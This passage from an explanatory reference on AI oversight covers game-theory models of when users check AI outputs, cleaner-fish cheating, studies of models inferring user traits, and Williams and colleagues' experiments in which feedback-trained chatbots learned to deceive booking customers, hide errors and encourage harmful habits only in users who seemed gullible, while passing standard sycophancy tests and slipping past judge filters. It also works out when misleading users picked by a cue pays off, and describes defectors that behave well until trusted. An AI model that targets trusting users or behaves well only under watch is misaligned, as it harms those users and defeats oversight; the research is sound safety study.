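None of the three includes anyone who checks. The third relies entirely on the penalty, and the monitoring cost doesn't appear in its condition. The penalty applies to unsafe developers even when no user checks, so it represents a regulator who can find unsafe systems without help from users.

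Bashir and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safe adoption requires affordable checking as well as adequate penalties. In their model, if unsafe systems are harmful and v is greater than c, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and checkers can help a population reach the third. The first can be hard to escape because a developer who switches to safe systems while nobody is buying pays for safety and earns nothing. Checkers also matter when penalties are too small to keep developers building safe systems, as in the main simulations, where v is 0.1 and c is 0.5.

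### Cycles of trust and vigilance

Those simulations began with equal numbers of each type. When the monitoring cost was low, withdrawing checkers became the most common users and developers quickly became safe. At a monitoring cost of 0.5, the population cycled. Trusting users were usually the largest group, but as they spread, developers became unsafe, which made checking worthwhile again. Checkers, mostly withdrawing ones, then increased until developers became safe again. At a monitoring cost of 1, trusting users spread first, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed, with nearly all developers unsafe and nearly all users avoiding their systems.

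The ranges in the table above help explain the difference. At a cost of 0.5, checking is still worthwhile when the share of safe developers falls well below half, so checkers have time to spread. At a cost of 1, leaving becomes the best option almost as soon as trusting stops being worthwhile.

The center of the cycles at 0.5 also follows from the payoffs. There, 88.6 percent of users are trusting, 11.4 percent are withdrawing checkers and 49 percent of developers are safe. Both groups of users earn 1.56 and both kinds of developer earn 3.5, so nobody gains by switching. Bashir and colleagues rule out mixtures of trusting users and checkers as balance points, but this mixture meets all the requirements for one at their own parameter values.

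Raising the penalty to 0.3 moves the center to 6 percent checkers and leaves the share of safe developers at 49 percent. Users respond to the stronger penalty by checking less, which cancels its effect on safety. Lowering the monitoring cost from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the share of checkers at 11.4 percent but raises the share of safe developers to 93 percent. In the example based on McNamara and colleagues' trust game, lowering the cost of checking also improved reliability without creating more checkers. As long as the penalty stays below the cost of safety, lowering the monitoring cost does more for safety than raising the penalty. Once the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, developers no longer have an incentive to be unsafe.

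Economists and political scientists see the same pattern in the inspection game, in which citizens choose whether to break a rule and inspectors choose whether to check. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the balance point, where the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch, and the inspection rate equals the gain from the crime divided by the penalty. A harsher penalty therefore leads to fewer inspections and the same amount of crime.

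Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of finite populations had a different outcome, because chance eventually pushes a cycling population to an extreme from which it can't return. Crime was then most likely to disappear when penalties were either heavy or barely larger than the gain from the crime, and least likely when they were intermediate. With only a handful of leading AI developers, chance could matter in a similar way, and a bad swing might not reverse itself. But the exact results may not carry over, because Ishikawa and Fontanari pay special attention to populations with very few inspectors, whereas users, who do the inspecting here, vastly outnumber developers.

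The problem can also arise within the training of a single system. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze a "solver", which answers questions, and an "auditor", which decides when to challenge the answers. The auditor is rewarded for catching bad answers but penalized for each audit. Punishing the solver more heavily discourages bad answers, which gives the auditor less reason to check. With fixed rewards, training usually doesn't settle on any combination of behaviors. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjusted the rewards during training. In an experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, this cut hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52 percent. The auditor checks less only if its rewards encourage it to, and whoever runs the training can change those rewards at any time, but nobody has that kind of control over the public.

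### Learning from experience

People don't always copy whoever is doing best. Many stick with what has worked for them. Bashir and colleagues therefore ran a second set of simulations with Q-learning, in which each user and developer keeps an estimate Q of how well each strategy pays and corrects it after every game:

Q ← Q + α × (payoff − Q).

Here α is the learning rate. The 100 users and 100 developers chose the strategy with the highest estimate, except 1 percent of the time, when they chose one at random.

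In these runs, most developers stayed safe at a monitoring cost of 1, which had caused a collapse before. Trusting users became more common, but enough relaxing checkers remained to make unsafe development unattractive. At a cost of 1.5, more developers turned unsafe and more users gave up on AI. At a cost of 2, relaxing and constant checkers died out quickly, and the population moved toward a state where developers built unsafe systems and nobody used them.

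One likely reason for the difference is that these learners never see how well others do. Someone who does fairly well by checking occasionally may keep doing it, unaware that trusting users do slightly better. Among users who copy those doing better, that small advantage is enough to make trust spread.

More experimentation also helped. When everyone tried a random strategy 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers were safe even at a monitoring cost of 2. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so experimentation alone keeps about 6 percent of users checking at any moment, roughly half of the 11.4 percent needed. New users of real products, who haven't yet formed a habit, might experiment in the same way. Faster learning made things worse because users stopped checking sooner. With a learning rate of 0.2 instead of 0.05, all developers were unsafe and nobody used their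 systems once the monitoring cost reached 1.5.

### Earning trust and then abusing it

The idea that trust means reduced checking is older than these models. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that people use trust as a shortcut, so that they don't have to work out every possible outcome of an interaction. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) builds the idea into an evolutionary model of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Checking whether the other player cooperated reduces the player's own payoff. A "trust-based cooperator" checks every round until the partner's good acts outnumber the bad ones by a set margin, and then checks only with probability p. This was the most common strategy when checking reduced the payoff by between zero and about 0.3, where mutual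 cooperation was worth 1.

Han and colleagues also included an opponent designed to exploit this habit. The "trust-based defector" cooperates until the other player trusts it, and cheats from then on. If trust takes θ rounds to establish, the expected number of rounds in which the defector can cheat before a check exposes it is

[1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] / p.

In a game of 50 rounds with θ = 3, a partner who still checks a quarter of the time loses about 4 rounds to the defector, and one who checks 4 percent of the time loses about 21. With the payoffs that Han and colleagues used, the defector earns about 10 points against the partner who checks more, while two trust-based cooperators who check that often earn 46 each. Against the partner who checks less, the defector earns 45 points, compared with 49 for cooperating. If checks fall to 3 percent of rounds, cheating earns more than cooperating.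 Occasional checks can therefore be enough to deter cheating, but slightly fewer may not deter it at all.

Defectors also took over when the stakes were very high and the interaction was short, because players had too little time to make up the loss from one betrayal. When checking took little effort but trusting players seldom did it, there was less cooperation than there would have been without trusting players. Han and colleagues assumed that defectors know exactly when their partner starts to trust them. They regard this as the worst case and suggest that users avoid revealing when they begin to trust.

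*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to games with weaker temptations to cheat and to players who sometimes make mistakes. Reduced checking increased cooperation most when the temptation to cheat was strong. It made little difference in games where both players mainly needed to coordinate, unless they made mistakes. A player who always checks punishes every mistake, which can set off a series of retaliations, while a trusting player overlooks most mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helped cooperation most when players made mistakes in about 2 to 3 percent of rounds. Real people also seem to cut back on checking. In an experiment the paper cites, participants checked less when checking cost money and in later rounds.

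Perret and colleagues compare the trust-based defector to an AI system that behaves well while developers watch it closely and pursues other goals once they relax. A company could treat its customers the same way, launching a carefully built product and cutting corners once they rely on it. *Trust or Check?* does not model this possibility, because its developers are either safe in every round or unsafe in every round.

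More users have to check if a developer can start out safe and turn unsafe later. Under the payoffs used by Bashir and colleagues, a developer who is safe for three rounds and unsafe for the next seven earns 37.8 from a trusting user and about 24 from a relaxing checker, who takes a while to notice the change. A developer who is always safe earns 35 from either. Switching therefore earns more than staying safe when more than about 80 percent of users are trusting and the rest are relaxing checkers. To deter the switch, about 20 percent of users have to check, instead of 11.4 percent, and they have to keep checking after the product has been safe for several rounds.

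### Checking the regulator instead

Users may find it easier to ask whether a competent authority has examined a system than to examine it themselves. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modeled this with populations of users, developers and regulators. Regulators can enforce safety rules or avoid the expense of enforcement. In the basic model they always do better by not enforcing the rules, so safe development never lasts, however severe the prescribed punishment.

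Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can set off another cycle. Regulators enforce the rules while there are violators to catch, so developers start to comply. Enforcement then no longer brings rewards, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. In some runs, this cycle continued indefinitely while all users kept trusting.

Alalawi and colleagues then let users adopt AI only if the regulator had a good reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding of 4 when people adopt AI and nothing when they don't, so a lax regulator now loses its funding. If enforcement costs 0.5, it is clearly worthwhile for the regulator, and trust, enforcement and safe development can persist together. If it costs 5, which is more than the funding it protects, careful users can't sustain enforcement on their own. Their caution may even hurt them, because they turn down systems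 that are unsafe but still useful.

The paper's model of conditional trust doesn't show that a minority of discerning users would be enough, or that they would last, although its subtitle calls them "vital". Users in the model either follow the regulator's reputation, which they learn without effort, or avoid AI altogether. Nobody can save effort by trusting blindly while others track the reputation, so the free riding that drives the cycles in *Trust or Check?* can't occur.

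In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the same three roles of user, developer and regulator. They told agents based on GPT-4o or Mistral Large what the payoffs were and asked each agent to choose. In single games, letting users follow the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant, while the Mistral agents mostly moved to no trust, no enforcement and unsafe development. Over ten rounds without the reputation option, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

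Since the two language models reacted in opposite ways to the same payoffs, the experiment is weak evidence of what human users or companies would do. It does show that the benefit of conditional trust depends on how the players respond to incentives, which evolutionary models assume. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of language model profoundly affects the results.

### What the models leave out

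Nobody has measured the payoffs in these models for a real AI product. The 88.6 percent threshold would be very different for a free chatbot that earns little from each user, or for a safety measure that costs a large part of the revenue. In the models, users can punish a developer only by leaving. An employee who must use the company's chosen assistant can check every answer and still not reduce the developer's income.

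Random pairing is another simplification. Real users choose their products, read reviews and ask friends, so one person's discovery can drive away many customers who never checked anything. That would give a small number of checkers more influence than they have in the model of Bashir and colleagues. But careful users may choose the same few dependable products, leaving other developers with almost no users who check. The model also assumes that checking takes every user the same effort, although an expert can often spot in seconds an error that would take a beginner an hour to find.

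In *Trust or Check?*, each developer has to offer every user the same product. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 from each trusting user but loses most of its income from checkers, while a safe developer earns 3.5 from each user of either kind. A developer who could be safe only with checkers would earn 3.5 from each of them and 3.9 from each trusting user, which is more in total than a safe or an unsafe developer would earn from any mix of the two kinds of user.

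## What changes when a system can tell users apart

A developer can be safe with users who check and unsafe with everyone else only if it can tell them apart. Its guesses can be wrong for some users, and how accurate they must be depends on how much it gains by being unsafe with users who don't check and how much it loses by being unsafe with users who do.

### When misleading users pays

The rule that follows is this reference's own simple model, not a published result. Suppose that a misleading answer earns the system g more than an honest one if the user doesn't check it, and L less if the user does. If a share v of a group is vigilant, misleading the whole group pays when (1 − v) × g is greater than v × L, which is the same as

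v < g / (g + L).

When a system treats all users alike, the test applies once, to the whole public. When it responds to a cue, the test applies separately to each group of users who show the same cue, and misleading users may be advantageous in one group but not in another. Training and competition can favor whatever behavior is advantageous without anyone at the company doing this calculation.

Bashir and colleagues' payoffs give values for g and L. Their unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a trusting user, compared with 3.5 for a safe one, so g is 0.4. From a user who always checks, it earns 0.39 instead of 3.5, so L is 3.11. The threshold is 0.4 / 3.51, or 11.4 percent, which matches the earlier result that unsafe development earns more once over 88.6 percent of users never check.

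### An example with a cue

Suppose 30 percent of users are vigilant. A system that is honest with everyone earns 3.50 per user. Misleading everyone would gain 0.4 per trusting user but lose 3.11 per vigilant user, lowering the average to 2.85. A system that treats all users the same therefore does better by staying honest.

Now suppose that 60 percent of trusting users and 2 percent of vigilant users show some cue, such as asking for "just the answer". Trusting users who show it make up 42 percent of the public, and vigilant users who show it make up 0.6 percent. Only 1.4 percent of the people showing the cue are vigilant, far below the threshold, compared with 51 percent of the people who don't show it. The most profitable policy is to mislead the first group and be honest with the second. It earns

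3.50 + 0.42 × 0.4 − 0.006 × 3.11 = 3.65

per user, and it misleads 42.6 percent of all users.

The cue doesn't have to be this accurate. Misleading the people who show it pays as long as

(share of trusting users who show it) / (share of vigilant users who show it) > (L / g) × v / (1 − v).

In the example, the right-hand side is about 3.3. The table holds the share of trusting users who show the cue at 60 percent and varies the share of vigilant users who show it.

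| Vigilant users who show the cue | Payoff per user from misleading everyone who shows it |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.67 |
| 2 percent | 3.65 |
| 10 percent | 3.57 |
| 18 percent | 3.50 (same as honesty) |
| 25 percent | 3.43 |

Weak cues can also be useful in combination. A cue that is twice as common among trusting users as among vigilant ones is too weak to use alone here. But two such cues, if independent, are four times as likely to appear together in a trusting user as in a vigilant one, which makes the pair strong enough to use.

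The extra profit is modest, though, at about 4 percent (from 3.50 to 3.65). The model also assumes that a system loses only the user who catches it. If a newspaper or a regulator might discover the practice, an expected loss of more than 0.15 per user would make honesty the better policy again.

### Whom one person's checking protects

If a system treats all users the same, Tomas's checking protects Ruth as long as more than 11.4 percent of users are vigilant. If the system can use the cue in the example, 79 percent would have to be vigilant before it would no longer benefit from misleading the people who show that cue. If Ruth became as vigilant as Tomas and her messages reflected it, her risk of being in the misled group would drop from 60 percent to 2 percent, but everyone else's risk would stay the same.

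Vigilant users' checking still protects some trusting users. The 40 percent of trusting users who don't show the cue get honest answers because the system can't tell them apart from the users who check. Better cues would shrink this group.

When few users are vigilant, a cue can even reduce the number of people the system misleads. If only 8 percent of users were vigilant, a uniform system would mislead everyone. With the same cue, the system would do best by misleading 55 percent of users and being honest with the rest, of whom about 18 percent would be vigilant. Conditional treatment therefore does the most harm when enough users are vigilant to keep a uniform system honest.

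Economists call the commercial version of this practice naïveté-based discrimination. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that tailoring can also benefit users, but the users in its model, unlike those who never check, know how well each provider would serve them.

### Cleaner fish

Biologists have watched conditional treatment develop in a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse. It eats parasites off larger "client" fish but prefers their mucus, and eating the mucus counts as cheating. Clients often swim away when a cleaner cheats.

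Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, tested whether cleaners behave better when they have more to lose. They replaced clients with plates carrying fish flakes, which stood for parasites, and prawn, which stood for mucus. Whenever a cleaner ate prawn, they took the plate away. For 12 of the cleaners they also took away a second plate, as though a waiting client had seen the cheating and left. These cleaners ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 out of 20 trials, compared with 1.5 for 12 others whose second plate stayed in the water. The cleaners in the first group were less restrained when they fed from the second plate or from a plate on its own, so the same fish gave better service when another client could still leave.

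The waiting clients have good reason to watch. In another of Bshary and Grutter's experiments, client fish spent more time near a cleaner they could see cooperating than near one whose behavior they couldn't judge.

Cleaners also respond to cues about punishment. Males chase and bite female partners whose cheating drives clients away. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012) found in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* that females cheat less beside a male they don't know, and that such males are more aggressive toward them. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021) found in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* that females ate an average of 4.5 flakes before taking prawn when the male could see them, and 3.6 when an opaque screen hid them. The difference is small. In a second experiment, females at first chose to feed behind an opaque barrier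 when the male was watching, but later preferred the transparent one, possibly because males punished them more for feeding out of sight.

Young cleaners can learn such distinctions by watching others. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020) report that juveniles who had watched adults with model clients learned to prefer the clients that tolerated cheating. The size of the temptation also matters, as expected from the rule above. In the feeding-plate experiments reported in *The interplay between satiation and temptation* (2025), well-fed cleaners cooperated more, but only when the temptation to cheat was low.

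Being watched doesn't always make cleaners honest. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (Binning, Rey and colleagues, 2017) describes individuals that sometimes stroke small local clients, which draws onlookers close enough to bite. Not all cleaning animals adjust their service, either. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* (2019) covers 1,028 cleanings. About 40 percent of them involved cheating, and no client responded aggressively.

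On the reef, an onlooker protects the client being cleaned, because a cleaner that cheats risks losing both. Conversations with a chatbot have no onlookers. Tomas can't see the answers Ruth gets, so a system that misleads her doesn't risk losing him.

### What language models can infer about a user

A cleaner can see who is watching, while a chatbot has to rely on text and any other information it has about the user. Text can reveal traits that users don't explicitly state. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves and asked another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to guess each person's traits from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes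 both wrong guesses and missed cases. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender, 0.51 for age group, and 0.78 for education, which they tested on 212 of the Indian participants.

The model correctly identified half of the women, and its error rates imply that it misidentified about 8 percent of the men as women, a ratio of about 6 to 1. If a model could recognize trusting users as well as this one recognized women, misleading the users it picked out would bring a net gain in the example above, where a ratio of 3.3 to 1 is enough.

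A model can infer much less from one conversation. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K2.6 guess users' traits from 7,481 single conversations. For education it scored 33.0 out of 100, about the same as random guessing (33.3) and far below always naming the most common level (59.7). It did better on English proficiency, scoring 70.4, compared with 58.9 for always naming the most common level. The two studies used different populations and education categories, but the length of the record probably explains much of the gap. Zaman and Garimella's model usually settled on the right gender and country within the first 5 percent of a person's history, which is still 50 messages for someone with 1,000.

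Many assistants now keep a record of each user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that build a profile of the user from past sessions and use different parts of it for different requests. Users may have no way to inspect or correct these profiles, a concern that *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of demographic guesses by language models, also raises. Account details can reveal more than the conversation does. The programming tool Claude Code, for example, gives the model the e-mail address of the user's account. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report in *User awareness in frontier models* that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when given a name and profession, recalled specific achievements of 61 to 71 percent of famous users.

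A user's education or fame is at best an indirect sign of whether they check an AI's answers. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied 13 user traits, including two more direct signs, trust in AI and tolerance for AI errors. They gave three small open models real conversations and had each model answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They then compressed the model's internal state into 128 numbers, from which they could recover its answers 75 to 77 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for random numbers. Changing the numbers changed what the models wrote, including which film they recommended, so a model's representation of a user can affect its behavior.

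Holmov and colleagues measured only what the models assumed about users, not whether those assumptions were correct. Llama 3.1 8B classified 94 percent of users as university-educated, and Qwen3 8B classified 85 percent as having a low tolerance for errors. An assumption that a model makes about almost everyone is of little use for telling users apart. None of these studies compared a model's guesses with a record of who actually checks answers, which would settle how good the cues are.

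Models also pick up on how people phrase a request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models appear to infer how committed a user is to a position and agree more with users who seem more committed. Commitment may be a more useful cue than education because it concerns the claim at hand.

### What makes targeting difficult

With the payoffs above, misleading one vigilant user cancels the gain from misleading nearly eight trusting users, so a system needs good evidence that a user is trusting before misleading them. However, the habits that distinguish vigilant users may leave few traces in a conversation. A person who checks an answer in another browser tab leaves no trace in the chat. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models were poor at detecting whether a speaker tends to find fault with others, because people rarely voice criticism unless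 someone prompts them.

The errors also follow stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella's model tended to read technical skill as male, Western or young, and it didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. If a system similarly took fluent, technical writing as a sign of vigilance, it would avoid misleading articulate people who never check, but would mislead some careful people who write simply. Misleading careful users would cost the developer money, while failing to mislead trusting ones would only be a missed opportunity, so training would do less to correct that failure.

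People who check some tasks and not others are even harder to classify. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites research in personality psychology showing that most variation in trait-related behavior occurs within individuals, not between them. Suppose a system identifies people who never check recipes and assumes they won't check medical answers either. If a fifth of them do check medical answers, the group is above the 11.4 percent threshold for that task, and the system loses more than it gains by misleading them. This problem only arises when the system relies on cues about the person. It could instead use the task itself as a cue, or revise its guess during the conversation. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a model usually adjusted its estimate of the user's age group within one or two turns after a different user took over.

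A system needs many conversations to learn to tell users apart by a rare cue. Suppose that it has misled 25 people who show the cue and none has caught it. If 11.4 percent of such people were vigilant, the chance that none of the 25 would catch it would be 0.886²⁵, or about 5 percent, so the cue is probably worth using. But if the cue appears in one conversation in a thousand, finding 25 cases takes about 25,000 conversations. If only one catch in ten leads to a complaint that the developer records, the same evidence requires about 260 cases and 260,000 conversations.

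Numbers like these would be prohibitive for a small training run, but they are trivial for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A clear enough cue also makes learning easier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models that learned to single out vulnerable users even when these users made up only 2 percent of the simulated population.

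### Pretending to check

If vigilant users get better answers, trusting users have a reason to imitate them. Ruth could end every question with "I'll be checking your sources" and then not check. In the example where 30 percent of users are vigilant, this gets her better answers if the system takes the sentence at face value. It would still work if every trusting user did the same, because about 30 percent of the people without the cue would be vigilant. But those who keep showing the cue do not benefit until about nine in ten of the others have hidden it.

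Pretending to be vigilant protects trusting users less when few users really check. With 8 percent vigilant users, it stops working once about 44 percent of the trusting users who used to show the cue have learned to hide it. Beyond that point, so few of the users without the cue really check that the system does better by misleading everyone, including those who check. The edible mealworms that looked like bitter ones also became less safe once they were common.

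Promising to check an answer takes a few seconds and checking it may take several minutes, so a system that learns from what users do next may learn to discount the promise. Holmov and colleagues found signs that models represent stated traits differently from inferred ones. They trained classifiers on models' internal states after statements such as "I don't really trust AI answers". The classifiers scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on traits that the models had inferred from natural conversations, where chance is 0.34. Classifiers trained on natural conversations scored 0.58 to 0.72 on stated traits, so a claim of skepticism probably still has some influence. Zhong and colleagues also found a difference. Telling a model that the user worked on AI alignment changed its behavior, but switching off reasoning reduced this effect much more than it reduced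 the effect of a name the model recognized.

Pretending can also backfire. In the models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the internal direction that separates skeptical from trusting users was closely aligned with the one that separates adversarial from benign users. Someone who sounds skeptical may therefore come across as hostile, which can affect the answers they get. When the researchers shifted one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, toward seeing the user as benign instead of adversarial, it refused 62 percent of harmful requests, down from 98 percent. Posing as an expert carries a different risk, described in the online post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*.

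Occasional real checks may work better than pretending. If Ruth checks a few answers at random, her messages can't reveal which ones. In Bashir and colleagues' ten-round game, if a user checks more than about 2.4 percent of rounds at random and leaves after finding a problem, an unsafe developer earns less from that user than a safe developer does. This figure assumes that every check succeeds and that the system is unsafe in every round. A system that misled Ruth only occasionally could get past her spot checks for much longer.

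## What training on user feedback rewards

A system can learn to treat users differently even if its developer never planned for it to. Williams and colleagues showed this in the founding experiment on the question, in which they trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users and tested whether the chatbots came to treat some users worse than others. Developers have good reasons to train on ratings from real users. Users supply them continuously and for free, and a product that earns more good ratings probably keeps more customers.

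### A loop of conversations and ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only examples marked good or bad. The updated model held the next batch of conversations, and this repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

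The loop contains no instructions for earning a high rating, so the model comes upon high-scoring replies by chance.

The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistant | Not hearing about errors | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
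| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse the user's views, however extreme |

In the first version of the experiment, every user was a *gameable user*, someone a system can get positive feedback from by harmful means. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, although the safety-trained model had behaved well in nearly all of them at the start. Some of it carried over to new situations, as when a model trained only to give advice on risky actions lied about bookings.

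Gameable users differ somewhat from trusting users. The booking customers come closest to being trusting users, since they can't see the error message and have no quick way to check. The therapy users know what they are getting and like it. Someone might look up every fact and still reward flattery. Both gameable and trusting users give feedback that fails to penalize a bad answer, and the training loop has no other source of information.

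### When only 2 percent of users are gameable

Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations of users. Before each conversation, the model read notes about the user, like those an assistant with a memory might keep. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The two groups also gave different feedback. In conversations about overspending, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve, while the others wanted it to tell them not to overspend.

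Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In two test conversations, the user was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was struggling to stay awake at work. A model trained with 10 percent gameable users told him to take a small dose when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. The same model suggested exercise or meditation when the notes described him as willing to examine what his addiction did to his family.

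A made-up example shows why this policy gets the highest ratings. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, and the other 98 percent of users do the reverse. Honest advice for everyone averages 8.88, and encouragement for everyone averages 3.12. Encouraging only the gameable users and being honest with the rest averages 9. If the model had to treat all users alike, honesty would get the higher average as long as gameable users were a minority. Once the model can tell the two groups apart, their shares of the population no longer affect which policy is best.

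Training compares replies to particular users, so the model can learn to treat gameable users differently even though this raises the average rating only from 8.88 to 9. In a conversation with a gameable user, the harmful reply scores six points higher than the alternative. Ratings from the other 98 percent don't discourage the harmful reply, because the model never gives it to them. If fewer users are gameable, the model mainly needs more conversations to find them. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the group shrank.

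### How much the model has to know

One objection is that a note describing a user as gullible is almost an instruction to the model on how to behave. Williams and colleagues therefore ran four more versions, in which gameable users made up half of the population.

In one version the only difference between the groups was their favorite color. Gameable users had red armbands or red stethoscope covers, and the others had blue stress balls or painted seascapes. The model learned to harm the users who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful at first. The cue therefore doesn't have to mean anything, as long as it correlates with the feedback.

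Two other versions had no notes. When the user's opening message made the difference fairly clear, the model again learned faster than before. When the message made the difference hard to tell, the model struggled in conversations with one exchange but had no trouble in those with two.

In the last version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

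That last result only partly answers the objection. When half of the users are gameable, a model with those error rates picks out a group that is 79 percent gameable. If 2 percent were gameable, the same error rates would produce a group that is only 7 percent gameable. With the ratings in the example above, encouraging that group would lower the model's score, because the threshold rule also applies among the people who show a cue. The experiment with rare gameable users used clear notes, and gameable users were common in the experiments with subtle cues. The combination most like a real product, in which gameable users are both rare and hard to recognize, remains untested.

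Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes citing the user's dependence on its guidance. These explanations are weak evidence of how the model reached its replies, because the instructions pressed it hard to explain its motives and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces its answer. But they do suggest that asking a model to think first is no safeguard, since the reasoning almost never led it to abandon the harmful advice.

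### Two remedies that partly failed

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training, using two public collections of examples of harmless and harmful replies. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data, probably because the safety data and the user feedback rarely conflict. A model can learn to refuse the requests in the safety collections and still encourage a gambler whose notes describe him as gullible.

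The second remedy was to filter the conversations with another model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed those it judged harmful before they could serve as good examples. Williams and colleagues tried a simple harmful-or-not judgment, a long list of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining versions didn't yield the sum of their benefits.

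The filter failed in different ways in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the destination. The judge let most of these conversations through, even though the researchers had told it that customers couldn't see the errors and that hiding them counted as deception.

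The second behavior may be worse for a customer. Someone given a false confirmation will discover the error by the time they reach the airport and can complain, but someone the assistant persuaded to stay home may never learn of the error. A filter works like a vigilant user who always checks in the same way, and training against it favors the bad answers that its check misses.

### Why standard tests found nothing

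Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through published tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One sycophancy test measures whether a model answers quiz questions less accurately when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Another measures whether a model's comments on a poem or an argument are kinder when the user claims to have written it.

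Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy model trained with 2 percent gameable users showed no difference from the original. The quiz questions and poems don't include notes about a gullible user, so they never triggered the harmful behavior. Adding safety data made some models score better than before training, but the harmful behavior in the therapy setting remained.

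A judge model could detect the harm in the therapy and political settings when given conversations like those used in training, but it had trouble with the subtler steering in the other two settings. Only the developer has those training conversations, which affects how outsiders should design an audit.

### What the simulation leaves open

The raters in this experiment followed their instructions. In the booking setting, Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated customer to dislike errors and told the assistant that customers would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting the risky action always turned out well for the user. The researchers acknowledge that parts of this setup are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to find out whether such behavior can emerge, and that the 2 percent result requires only a few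 people to give feedback of this kind.

This is a fair defense of the mechanism, though it leaves open how often the mechanism operates. The experiment shows what training does once gameable feedback exists, but it can't measure how many real users give such feedback or how clearly their messages reveal that they do.

Model size is a smaller worry. The same behavior emerged in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. An earlier version of the experiment with a different training method gave similar results, though more slowly. All of these models are weak by current standards. Stronger models can read users better, which should make targeting easier, but they also start with more thorough safety training. Nobody can tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

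More importantly, Williams and colleagues mostly trained on user ratings alone, whereas companies that use such ratings combine them with other signals, such as scores for accuracy and safety.

### What real users reward

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some real feedback can be gamed. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used automated classifiers to look for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to confirm what the user already thought, including delusions of persecution.

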